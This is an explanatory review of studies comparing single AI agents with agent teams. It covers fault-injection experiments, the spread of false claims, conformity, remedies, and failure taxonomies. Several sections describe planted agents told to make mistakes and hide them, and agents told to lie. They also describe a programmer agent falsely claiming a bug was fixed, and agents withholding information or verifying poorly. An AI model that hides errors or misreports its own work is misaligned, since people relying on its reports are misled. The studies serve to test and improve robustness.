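| Model and domain | Single agent | Team | Team without a token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, phone company | 32.7% | 19.3% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, phone company | 34.0% | 12.0% | 34.7% |
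| GPT-5 nano, airline | 42.7% | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, phone company | 91.3% | 10.7% | not tested |

The team did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations and about equally well in the other. In the first two rows, the single agent was clearly below 45%, so the rule predicted a gain, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. The rule was right in ten other combinations, but the single agent was above the threshold in all of them, so the simpler rule "always use a single agent" would have been right too.

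Conversations that ran out of tokens accounted for 74% of the team's loss. But even without the token limit, the team using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite only matched the single agent and used 5.5 times as many tokens, while the team using GPT-5 nano still scored ten points lower on the phone company's tasks. The separate agents also did little, if anything, to prevent wrong changes to the database, which they might have been expected to catch. These fell from 55 to 43 in 1,950 conversations, which could be chance, while failures to make a necessary change rose from 126 to 268.

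A flaw in the team's design limits what we can conclude from this. The orchestrator gave the database agent orders without seeing the list of available tools. The database agent carried out only a quarter of the orders for changes exactly as written, and 13% of them named a tool that did not exist. When Yang and Shi later showed the orchestrator the tool definitions in a small trial, the database agent carried out 13 of 18 orders exactly as written, but they did not repeat the full experiment. A better team might therefore have lost by less, or even won on the weak models' tasks.

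The result also depends on which model plays the customer. When Yang and Shi used a different one, GPT-5 nano's team beat the single agent by ten points instead of three on the airline tasks. This was the only clear gain for a team in the study, and it could be due to chance because the study ran many tests.

Task structure explains much of the contrast with Kim and colleagues' finance results. Three analysts can read different filings at the same time, but a customer service team has only one conversation, and each step depends on the customer's last reply. The orchestrator has to pass on every request and read every result, much as in the crafting example. It is still unclear whether weak models gain more from teams than strong ones do. Yang and Shi estimated that the team's disadvantage grew with the model's ability, but the margin of error was wide enough that there could be no relationship,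 or even the opposite one.

### Small models together, large models alone

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* reports that, on tasks like those in GAIA, a team of small models with an orchestrator consistently beat much larger single models, even when the large models had the same kind of direct access to tools. The comparison changes the size of the model as well as the layout, so it does not contradict the finding that single agents usually match teams. It suggests that organisation can sometimes make up for a weaker model, which matters to a developer choosing between many cheap calls and a few expensive ones. It does not establish that large models would also gain from working in a team.

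The results differ on which agent in a team needs the strongest model. In the small-model teams, the orchestrator's ability mattered most, and extra reasoning by the other agents helped little or hurt. Kim and colleagues found the opposite on BrowseComp-Plus. A centralised team with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as orchestrator and Sonnet 4.5 agents below it scored 42%, compared with 37% when the models swapped roles. Putting the stronger model below the orchestrator also worked better for pairs of OpenAI and Google models, but by only two and five points on 100 tasks. A plausible explanation is that web research depends on the agents that read the pages, while GAIA's mixed tasks require more planning. The differences in Kim and colleagues' test are also small enough to be due to chance.

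More capable models are not necessarily better partners. In *CooperBench*, two of the strongest models tested succeeded about half as often in pairs as alone. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, *CooperBench*'s senior author, Diyi Yang, identifies social intelligence rather than coding skill as the main bottleneck. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in a simpler setting, where agents lost nothing by helping each other and were explicitly told to do so. More capable models were not reliably more cooperative. If this holds for newer models, better coding or reasoning alone will not remove the performance loss from working in a team.

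### A test with models of late 2026

Most of these experiments used models that are now a year or more old. *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 to plan power plants, storage and local networks in ten scenarios for parts of the United States, South Africa, Mexico and Brazil. It compared a single agent, which kept one conversation and a set of notes, with a team of ten roles, including specialists that made proposals, an orchestrator, a critic and a judge that decided when to stop.

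The single agent and the team both found an acceptable plan in every scenario. For the same model and scenario, the costs of the resulting electricity systems differed by less than 0.3%. The single agent's plan was cheaper in nine cases, the team's in three, and the two cost the same in eight. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the team never found a cheaper plan than the single agent.

Conventional software handled much of the task in both layouts. The agents set limits, such as how much wind power each region could build, and an optimisation program found the cheapest system within those limits. Each search started from a design that allowed every technology, and the software kept the cheapest acceptable plan it found. Both layouts therefore started well and were protected from later mistakes, which left little for ten specialised roles to improve.

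## Experiments that plant an error in a team

A controlled comparison measures how often a team succeeds but doesn't show which mistake made it fail, so researchers plant a known error in a working team. They might instruct one agent to make mistakes, alter a message between agents, or add a false statement to an agent's context. They run the same task with and without the error. If they hold everything else constant, any consistent difference in the results comes from the error. The record of the run also shows which way the error travelled and whether any agent stopped it.

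GPTSwarm's developers used a simple version of this method when they told half of each team to lie. The method also reliably identifies the agent at fault, and *Aegis* used it to build a collection of 9,533 runs with the faulty agent labelled.

### Faulty agents in three kinds of team

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested six existing systems with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Two were chains, including MetaGPT; two were flat groups, whose agents all exchange messages as equals; and two were hierarchies, in which one agent ranks above others that also talk to each other.

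The researchers planted errors in two ways. In the first, a language model rewrote one agent's instructions so that the agent did its usual job but made mistakes the others were unlikely to notice. In the second, a program intercepted one agent's messages and replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences in each with wrong ones. The teams wrote short programs for HumanEval, answered arithmetic trick questions, translated text, and judged which of two chatbot replies was better. The table gives average scores out of 100.

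| Layout | GPT-4o, no fault | GPT-4o, faulty agent | GPT-4o, corrupted messages | Average drop, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 67.2 | 30.1 | 44.1 | 23.7 |
| Flat group | 67.5 | 56.9 | 60.5 | 10.5 |
| Hierarchy | 67.8 | 60.8 | 64.0 | 5.5 |

Huang and colleagues recommend hierarchies on this basis, but they tested only two systems of each kind, and systems of the same kind could differ a great deal. When they corrupted messages on HumanEval with GPT-3.5, MetaGPT (a chain) and AgentVerse (a hierarchy) each lost 23 points, while the other hierarchy, a debate system called MAD, lost only 8.5. In MAD, a judge reads the answers of two debaters, and only one debater was faulty. The other debater's answer to the same question probably protected the system more than the judge's position above the debaters did.

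Programming scores fell most, by an average of 22.6 points, compared with 9.9 for arithmetic, 5.4 for judging replies and 4.7 for translation. The small drop in translation may be due more to the test than to the teams, because a single GPT-3.5 agent with faulty instructions scored exactly the same on translation as one without them.

The kind of error also mattered. On HumanEval with GPT-3.5, syntax errors lowered the average score from 64.7 to 47.8, and semantic errors, such as a loop that starts at the wrong number, lowered it to 39.2. One of the chains runs its code through a compiler. It lost less than a point to syntax errors but 35 points to semantic errors, which a compiler does not detect.

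Increasing the number of faulty messages lowered scores more than increasing the number of errors in each one. When 20% of the messages had errors in 20% of their lines, the average score was 60.6. Tripling the number of faulty messages reduced it to 47.5, while tripling the number of wrong lines in each faulty message reduced it to 53.8. Three of the six systems improved when the share of wrong lines rose from 40% to 60%, because the other agents noticed that something was wrong and asked for a correction.

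### Whether the evidence has a second route

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran a much larger experiment with newer models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and two versions of Qwen. They built three teams in AutoGen and gave them 100 tasks involving websites, office work and software repairs. In 15,882 runs, they made a message disappear, arrive late, arrive out of date, lose part of its content or carry false content.

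In the chain, a worker gathers evidence and sends it to a verifier, which passes it to an agent that makes the final decision. In the hierarchy, the worker reports to a supervisor that both checks the evidence and makes the decision. The third team, which Zhou and colleagues call flat, is the chain with a direct link added from the worker to the deciding agent. After a fault, the flat team succeeded in 53.0% of runs, compared with 3.3% for the chain and 3.2% for the hierarchy.

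These results seem to contradict those of Huang and colleagues, whose hierarchical teams did best. But the supervisor in this experiment depended on one worker's report, while MAD's judge could compare two answers. In both experiments, the resilient teams had a second source of information that the fault did not reach.

This advantage is partly built into the design, because the direct link carried a copy of the evidence from before the fault. When the fault came before the worker had the evidence, the flat team led by less than one percentage point. In matched runs, replacing the base model rescued at most 4.5% of the failures, while changing to the flat layout rescued 19% to 27%.

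A second look at the source can serve the same purpose as a second link. In one group of tasks, the worker searched the administration pages of an online shop step by step. Zhou and colleagues deleted one of the worker's observations in each of 110 runs with DeepSeek. The team later received another table from the site in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed.

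In 20.7% of the failures with complete records, the run continued without any warning sign. These silent failures came mostly from incomplete messages. When part of a message was missing, 76.2% of the failures were silent, compared with 26.3% when the content was false. Lost messages hardly ever caused silent failures, because an agent that is waiting for a message has an obvious problem. The flat team failed silently in 16.6% of runs and the chain in 17.6%, so the flat team's second link did little to prevent these failures.

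The scoring makes some of these failures look worse than they were, because many tasks required supporting evidence along with the final result. In one silent failure that Zhou and colleagues describe, the team's answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because three pieces of evidence were missing.

### From a statement to a premise

An error becomes harder to remove as other agents use it. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed one false statement through teams of three or four agents in six frameworks, including AutoGen and MetaGPT. They put the statement, a plausible but outdated notice about where the project's data had moved, in the first agent's instructions. They counted an agent as having adopted the notice if its output repeated or relied on it, unless the agent explicitly rejected it.

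Suppose the notice names a database that the company no longer uses. The product manager first **states** that the data are in this database. The architect **repeats** the statement in the design, where it no longer has a source and looks like any other requirement. The engineer **builds** on it by writing code for the old database's tables, and the tester checks the code against the design. If a reviewer then points out the mistake, the other agents may **defend** the old database because the requirements, design, code and tests they can see all support it.

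The first three stages happened very reliably in Xie and colleagues' experiment. Every agent adopted the notice in five of the six frameworks, and 89.2% did in the sixth, LangChain. The notice spread even in teams that included a reviewer or tester. According to *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a false claim can also last beyond the conversation if agents store it and later retrieve it as established information.

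Xie and colleagues describe the spread with an equation borrowed from models of epidemics. If *s*ᵢ is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim, then one round later it is

*s*ᵢ′ = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ + (1 − *s*ᵢ) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − β*s*ⱼ)]

Here β is the chance that one agent's message leads a reader to adopt the claim, δ is the chance that an agent drops it again, and the product covers all the agents *j* that agent *i* reads. For five agents that all read each other, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. An agent that reads the claim in one message therefore has a 37% chance of adopting it. If four agents repeat the claim, the chance rises to 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84%, even though all four got it from the same place and provide no more evidence than one.

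Xie and colleagues obtained the fitted values by tracking a meaningless code word, so the values measure copying rather than belief. They also propose a warning rule that an error grows if β times the network's spectral radius exceeds δ. The spectral radius is the size of the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of which agents read which others, and it is 4 for these five agents. For a one-way chain it is 0, so the rule predicts no growth, yet 92% of the chain's agents ended up with the code word. An error can spread through a chain without multiplying, by passing from each agent to the next.

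The effect of an error depends heavily on which agent it starts with. In LangGraph's centralised team, all the agents adopted the notice when it started with the supervisor, but only 9.7% did when it started with a worker. The figures for CrewAI, another centralised team, were 100% and 15.9%. Huang and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction, with MetaGPT scoring 22.0 on HumanEval with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer.

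There is less evidence for the last stage, in which agents resist correction. Xie and colleagues report that correcting the error in round 2, 4 or 6 left 1.0, 2.9 or 3.9 "polluted rounds" respectively. But this counts the erroneous text written before the correction, which grows with time, so it does not show that late corrections fail more often. Better evidence comes from discussions in which the errors arose naturally. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that agents were 1.62 times as likely to ignore a correction after they had agreed too early.

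Agents can also accept a false claim that a problem is solved. Huang and colleagues describe a reviewer that rejected a faulty program, then approved it when the programmer returned it with the same bug and a comment saying the bug was fixed.

### Giving up a right answer

An agent may also accept a false statement because several others agree on it. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open models questions on science, logic and the lengths of lines, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models switched from their own answer to the wrong one in 13.3% of trials, or 6.7% when they reasoned step by step first. In a classic psychology experiment by Solomon Asch, people went along with the group's wrong answer about 32% of the time.

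The participants' group labels affected the model's conformity. When the prompt assigned the model and all seven participants to the same group, conformity rose to an average of 16.7%. When the seven belonged to a different group, it fell to 7.6%. Even the meaningless labels "Group Blue" and "Group Green" had this effect, so a team's role names and model names might also influence whom its agents believe. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of the difference.

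A single participant who gave the right answer did little to stop the models from conforming to a wrong majority. In Asch's experiments with people, one such ally reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. When the majority and the ally both came from the model's own group, the models conformed 16.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as without the ally. When the ally came from the other group, they conformed more often (21.4%). A developer therefore can't rely on one dissenting verifier to change the other agents' answers.

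*Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of four models and found that agents that had given in to the majority still represented the premise behind their first answer. When the experiment hid or removed each agent's earlier answer from its context, the share of Qwen3.5-4B agents that gave in rose from 8% to 89%. Keeping an agent's first answer in its context therefore seems important, at least for some small models, and software that shortens the conversation history could remove it by accident.

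The same pressure appears without planted answers. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, let three agents debate for two rounds and compared their final vote with a vote on their first answers. They formed ten teams from GPT-4o-mini and two weaker models, Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On MMLU, debate lowered the accuracy of a team of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent from 51.8% to 43.6%. It raised the accuracy of a team with one agent of each kind from 57.8% to 63.4%, so a team with weak members can still benefit from debate. Across the ten teams and three sets of questions, debate lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 comparisons, often by less than the margin of error.

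### Remedies and their costs

The table shows the main remedies researchers have tested. The results in different rows come from different tasks and faults, so they cannot be used to rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Result | Cost or false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent may challenge what it receives (Huang and colleagues) | Score with a faulty coder rises from 43.3 to 70.7 | Score without a fault falls from 76.2 to 74.6 |
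| A reviewing agent corrects every message (Huang and colleagues) | Same test, from 43.3 to 74.4 | An extra model call per message; score without a fault is 76.4 |
| Check for missing evidence and fetch it again (Zhou and colleagues) | Success with incomplete messages rises from 44.4% to 77.8% | No extra fetches in fault-free runs |
| Record the source and status of each claim (Xie and colleagues) | 95% of results usable and free of the false claim, against 83% when agents review their own work | About 20,000 tokens per good result, against 12,500 |
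| Vote on independent answers without debate (Wynn and colleagues) | More accurate than debate in 21 of 30 comparisons | Saves the calls for the debate |

The fault had lowered the score from 76.2 to 43.3. Combining the right to challenge with the reviewing agent raised it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. Neither remedy was better in every case. When Huang and colleagues corrupted the messages instead, the right to challenge worked better than the reviewer (72.0 against 67.7). Both remedies had little effect on sound teams, which suggests that false alarms did little harm. However, these tests used short HumanEval functions, which a reviewer can largely solve for itself. A market report would be harder to review without repeating the research.

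Zhou and colleagues' check looks for required evidence and fetches it again only if something is missing or inconsistent. In their test on forum tasks, this restored the success rate to the level of runs without a fault. The check needs a sound source to fetch from, since sending the same faulty evidence again would not help. In a smaller test with false evidence, all 18 runs of the chain recovered with the check, but none did when the fault also affected the newly fetched evidence.

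With the record of sources, a program splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It blocks contradictions and sends them back to the agent with the reason. In the version that uses the fewest tokens, it marks other unconfirmed claims as uncertain and lets them pass. The table gives averages for this version in MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph when Xie and colleagues inserted a plain false claim. Checking every uncertain claim used about 55,000 tokens per good result and was no more successful. The checks relied partly on a knowledge base that the researchers built, and a company may have nothing comparable for its own subject.

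Detecting an error helps little if the team can still use it. In another test, Xie and colleagues kept the checks but removed the blocking step, and only 3.1% of results stayed free of the false claim, about the same as with no protection (2.2%). Blocking too much can also make results unusable. AGrail, a guard that judges whole messages, kept the plain false claim out of about 97% of results in the three frameworks, but only 31% of the results were both clean and usable. Checking single claims lets the program send back one sentence instead of stopping the whole message.

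Having agents answer independently can't correct a misconception they share, and it doesn't suit tasks in which one agent needs another's output to start.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Some planted errors are harder to notice than natural ones. Huang and colleagues, for example, instructed their faulty agents to hide their mistakes. The chains lost more with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, probably because the better model followed those instructions more closely. Other planted errors stand out, which can help the team. In one HumanEval task, an inserted error drew another agent's attention to the code, and the correction also fixed an older mistake that nobody had noticed. The measured drop in performance is therefore the damage minus any such accidental benefit.

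How an error enters a team also affects how far it spreads. Xie and colleagues' outdated notice spread through nearly every team when it was part of an agent's instructions, which agents are supposed to trust. In a separate test, they inserted a plain false claim through an ordinary message, and it reached the final product in less than 12% of tasks in every setting except MetaGPT on multi-step maths, where the figure was 46.7%. The claims also differed, so the point of entry may not explain the whole gap. Natural hallucinations can even fade, as they did in the chains that Jamshidi and colleagues studied.

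Planted errors may also exaggerate how well reviewers catch mistakes. If a researcher changes one correct line of code, the other agents can still write that line correctly. A natural error may come from a flaw in the base model, which a reviewer built on the same model shares. A test of a reviewer should therefore include mistakes that the team's own base model has made.

These experiments measure how much damage an error does once it occurs, not how often errors occur. When a fault occurred, Zhou and colleagues' chain failed on about 97% of the tasks it could solve without one. If such a fault occurs in one run out of a thousand, the team loses only about one success in a thousand. Ordinary mistakes are far more common and often harmless. Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91.2% of the 500 successful discussions they examined.

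## What annotated records of failed runs show

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, presents the best-known collection of labelled traces from ordinary runs, in which nobody planted an error. It sorts the failures into 14 modes, called the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Many later studies of failed runs use this taxonomy or dispute it.

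### From 150 traces to fourteen failure modes

Six experts read 150 traces. Instead of starting from a list of expected faults, they described what they saw, grouped similar descriptions and revised the groups as they read more. To check that different people would apply the definitions in the same way, annotators then labelled 15 traces independently and calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

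κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of labels on which the annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Their score was 0.88, which corresponds to agreement on 94% of labels if chance would produce agreement on half. Fifteen traces is a small sample, though, and the annotators had refined the definitions together, so outsiders might agree less often.

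A language model then labelled 1,642 traces from seven systems, including MetaGPT, ChatDev, AG2 and Magentic-One. Its kappa with the human experts was 0.77.

| Category | Failure mode | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeats steps it has already done | 15.7% |
| | Does not recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeys the task's instructions | 11.8% |
| | Loses earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
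| | Steps outside its role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Guesses instead of asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarts the conversation without reason | 2.2% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholds information | 0.8% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Checks the work wrongly | 9.1% |
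| | Checks too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Ends the task too early | 6.2% |

The table's percentages are shares of labels, not of runs, because one run can have several labels. Repeated steps, for example, account for 15.7% of labels. Stopping too late and stopping too early together account for 18.6%, so the trouble AutoGen's developers had with ending conversations is common in other systems too.

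Only two failure modes in the second category, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, require a second agent, and they make up 2.7% of the labels. A single agent can also drift off its task, act against its own reasoning or guess instead of asking the user. The whole category covers about a third of failures, so its name overstates how many are known to come from agents working together. Teamwork may make the other modes more common, but finding out would take labelled runs of single agents on the same tasks.

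### A login that could not succeed

In one of the Berkeley traces, a supervisor agent needs information from a user's phone account, which a phone agent operates. The phone agent has access to the login instructions, which require a phone number as the username. The supervisor sends a different kind of username, and the login fails. The phone agent never mentions the required format, and the supervisor never asks about it. After several more failed attempts, the supervisor gives up and marks the task as failed.

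The run illustrates two failure modes, because the phone agent withheld information and the supervisor failed to ask for clarification. A better message from either agent could have prevented the failure. A single agent would have had the login instructions and the supervisor's information in the same context. The supervisor would also have learned the format without the phone agent's help if the login had returned an error stating that the username must be a phone number and the software had passed that error on unchanged.

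Withholding information is the rarest failure mode in the table, but the count may be too low. The labeller has to compare what an agent wrote with the information it had to spot this failure, whereas a repeated step is visible in the trace.

### Failure profiles of different systems

The seven systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. The researchers tested them on different benchmarks, so the rates cannot be used to rank them. The systems also failed in different ways. The system for AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps, often ended tasks too early, while OpenManus, a general-purpose assistant, often repeated steps.

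MetaGPT and ChatDev allow a closer comparison because both ran on GPT-4o and wrote programs from the same kind of request. MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two categories but 1.56 times as many in verification. This fits their designs, since MetaGPT's agents hand over documents in a set format, while ChatDev has separate phases for reviewing and testing. However, some of MetaGPT's extra verification failures could come from runs that got further, because a team that goes wrong early has less finished work to check.

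Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also linked particular layouts to particular failures in their forecasting experiment, though only through three examples. When agents criticised each other's forecasts, they abandoned a correct minority view. In a chain, the later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. A third method, based on consensus, pulled the forecasts towards the middle, a failure that did not clearly match any of the 14 modes.

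### Design or model

Cemri, Pan and colleagues argue that many failures come from how developers design a team and not only from the limits of its base model. If so, better models alone will not fix them. The frequencies in the table cannot settle this, because they deliberately studied failures that a better design could reduce and set hallucination aside. Hallucinations can still be counted as other failure modes. *LumiMAS* (2025), which introduces a monitoring system for teams, associates hallucination with three modes that MAST classifies as misalignment between agents: restarting the conversation, drifting from the task and acting against one's own reasoning.

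It can also be unclear whether the design or the model caused a failure. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, which starts by having a model list, in a fixed format, the agents needed for the team. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, formatting errors caused 57% of the failures on MATH, 53% on MMLU-Pro and 22% on a set of graduate-level science questions. The model did not follow the format, but the design depended on it, so a developer could blame either.

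Repairs give better evidence because the model stays the same while the design changes. Cemri, Pan and colleagues first rewrote ChatDev's role prompts so that agents kept to their roles and respected the company's hierarchy. This raised the success rate on 32 requests for programs from 25.0% to 34.4%. ChatDev normally goes through its phases once, but their second repair let it return to earlier phases until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the team had dealt with every review comment. This raised the success rate to 40.6%.

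These repairs show that design has some effect, but the best version still failed on most requests. The gains were only three and five more working programs out of 32 requests, so chance could explain much of them. ChatDev already solved 89.6% of the tasks on HumanEval, and the two repairs raised that to 90.3% and 91.5%.

The researchers also tried two repairs on a two-agent AG2 team that solved school maths problems. They wrote a clearer prompt with a section on checking the answer and, separately, replaced the two agents with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier. With GPT-4, the new prompt raised accuracy from 84.8% to 89.8%, while the new team reached only 85.5%. With GPT-4o, both repairs reached about 89%. The better prompt was therefore at least as useful as the new team structure, whose value depended on the model.

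### The same labels on newer models

The Berkeley traces came mostly from models of the GPT-4o generation. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied MAST to 310 runs in which newer models, three in all, tried to find the causes of failures in computer systems. Each run used a single agent instead of a team, so the results show how well the labels fit newer models but not how teams of those models fail.

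| Base model | Share of true causes found | Failure modes per failed run | Runs that lost earlier history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.5% | 2.6 | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6% | 4.7 | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 5.3 | 24% |

With the same kind of agent, changing the model made a difference of 63 points. The ChatDev repairs gained at most 16 points on a different task. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but it is hard to argue from them that design generally matters more than the model. Design clearly does matter more for some faults, such as the lost and corrupted messages in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, where adding a second route for the evidence rescued far more runs than changing the base model did.

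Sebin and colleagues also labelled successful runs, which shows whether a failure mode is harmful. Repeating steps is the most frequent label in the Berkeley data, yet it appeared in over 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs. An agent investigating an outage may have good reason to query the same measurement again to see whether a service has recovered. Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps less in its failed runs than in its successful ones. Counting failure modes only in failed runs can therefore mislead readers about what needs fixing.

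Wrong verification was much more closely linked to failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which also applied MAST to IT investigations, found it in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with one model. The figures were 83% and 43% with a second model, and 94% and 50% with a third. Some of this gap probably follows from the definition, because an agent that approves its own wrong answer has both failed and verified wrongly. Sebin and colleagues describe wrong verification as the strongest predictor of failure, but elsewhere in their article they list it among the recoverable faults.

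They advise requiring evidence from a tool, such as a cleared alert, before the agent may finish, and putting stopping rules in ordinary software. They write that prompt changes improve performance by up to about 15.6%, while structural changes, such as an agent that keeps the others informed, improve it by up to 53%. But the 15.6-point gain in the Berkeley study came from changing ChatDev's order of work, which is a structural change, and the article does not describe the experiment behind the 53%. The comparison is therefore weak support for structural repairs.

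*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied MAST to agents that can consult a stronger model. The most common failures were ignoring another agent's input and verifying incorrectly. Ignored input made up only 1.9% of the Berkeley labels, but in this system the second model is there only to give advice. Ignored input was especially common on SWE-bench when the agent did not decide for itself when to consult the advisor, and much less common on τ²-bench, the customer service benchmark. How often each failure mode occurs therefore depends on what the agents are supposed to do for each other, so the Berkeley percentages probably do not apply to other kinds of team.

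Single agents built on newer models fail in similar ways to teams. *Claw-Eval* (2026) identifies eight failure modes from a manual reading of 100 failed runs and uses them to sort 648 cases in which a model failed the same task three times. In the largest group, 21.9% of the cases, the agent acted on an assumption without reading the data it had received. The phone agent in the login example may have made a similar mistake, since the username format was in its instructions.

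### Whether one list can fit every system

MAST covers only some of what goes wrong in practice. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures from research papers and from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report problems, and sorted them into 65 types. About 63% of the GitHub failures belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. The researchers also checked 50 of the GitHub failures individually and judged that 39 fit no MAST mode. The individual judgments matched the type-based ones in only 36 of the 50 cases, so the exact share is uncertain. MAST does distinguish coordination failures more finely than the 65 types do.

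*MAADBench* (2026) adds two categories that matter especially for understanding how errors spread. One covers failures of an individual agent's abilities, including mistakes in arithmetic or logic and falling for misleading information. The other, error propagation, covers any action that fails because an earlier one did. Without the second category, a labeller might count one original mistake and its consequences as several separate failures.

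Some of MAST's creators now think no fixed list can be complete, because many failures depend on an agent's role or the subject it works on. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) introduce AdaMAST, which uses language models to write a new list of failure modes for each system from its own traces. Four models then label traces that were not used to write the list, and the program revises the list if their labels differ too much. In one of the resulting modes, a programming agent commits to a quick, greedy method on a problem that needs a more thorough one.

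They made lists of failure modes for six subject areas and compared each pair of lists by dividing the number of shared modes by the number of distinct modes across the two. The average was 0.14, which for two lists of 20 modes each would mean about five in common. The low figure supports the case for separate lists, though two models could also describe the same failure differently enough for it to count as two.

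A second test compared model-written labels with those of human experts on TRAIL, a collection of annotated agent runs. Models agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.682 when they used the AdaMAST list, and 0.516 when they used the list TRAIL's developers wrote by hand.

The lists are also useful during a run. SWE-agent, a single programming agent, solved 60% of a small set of software repairs when it criticised its work in free text, 68% when it checked its work against the original MAST list, and 70% with the custom AdaMAST list. Naming common failures therefore seems to help, but the custom list added little in this test. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, improved from 64.0% to 70.7% with an AdaMAST list.

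### Which agent made the decisive mistake

To repair a team of agents, a developer needs to know where a run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. In MetaGPT's colour-meter example, the product manager probably made the decisive error by misstating the request, even though the engineer wrote the wrong program.

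Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When from 184 failed runs. Of these, 126 came from teams that an algorithm had designed for individual questions, and 58 came from Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of five agents. Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run.

The experts spent about 84 hours on this, or 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed these until they agreed. They did not correct the supposed mistakes and run the system again, so the labels are careful judgments about cause, not experimental results. Assigning cause is difficult in cases like the phone login, where either the phone agent or the supervisor could have prevented the failure, but only one of them gets the blame under the rule of choosing the earliest mistake.

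Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the decisive errors. Using the best method for each task, it named the correct agent in 53.5% of cases and the correct step in 14.2%. These figures are averages over both kinds of team, and over tests where GPT-4o was and wasn't given the correct answer to the original question. Random guessing would find the step 11.6% of the time on the same average, so GPT-4o was barely better than chance at finding the step.

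Newer models do much better. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested Claude Opus 5 on the same runs. The table combines their results with those of Zhang and colleagues. No method in the table had access to the correct answer.

| Method | Generated teams: agent | Generated teams: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
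|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole trace at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Opus 5, whole trace at once | 67.2% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| Opus 5, one step at a time | 54.4% | 42.4% | 58.6% | 25.9% |
| Opus 5, influence graph | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

To build the influence graph in the last row, one agent divides the trace into pieces of work and draws an arrow wherever a later piece reused something from an earlier one in a way connected with the failure. A second agent starts from a suspicious piece and follows the arrows backwards, moving the blame to an earlier piece only if the original trace confirms that the error came from there. In the market report on electric bicycles, the second agent might start with an impossible market share in the final text and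 trace it to the sales agent's table.

Much of the benefit comes from a simpler change, grouping consecutive steps by the same agent. When Bakish and colleagues made only this change, the older Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 20.6% to 48.4% on the generated teams. Opus 5 improved only from 46.4% to 48.8%, probably because it could already follow the structure of the raw trace.

Even the best method misses the decisive step in about 70% of Magentic-One's runs, which can have more than a hundred steps. Bakish and colleagues report that their method came within three steps of the decisive one in 84% of the generated teams' runs, but those runs have at most ten steps, so that margin could cover most of the run.

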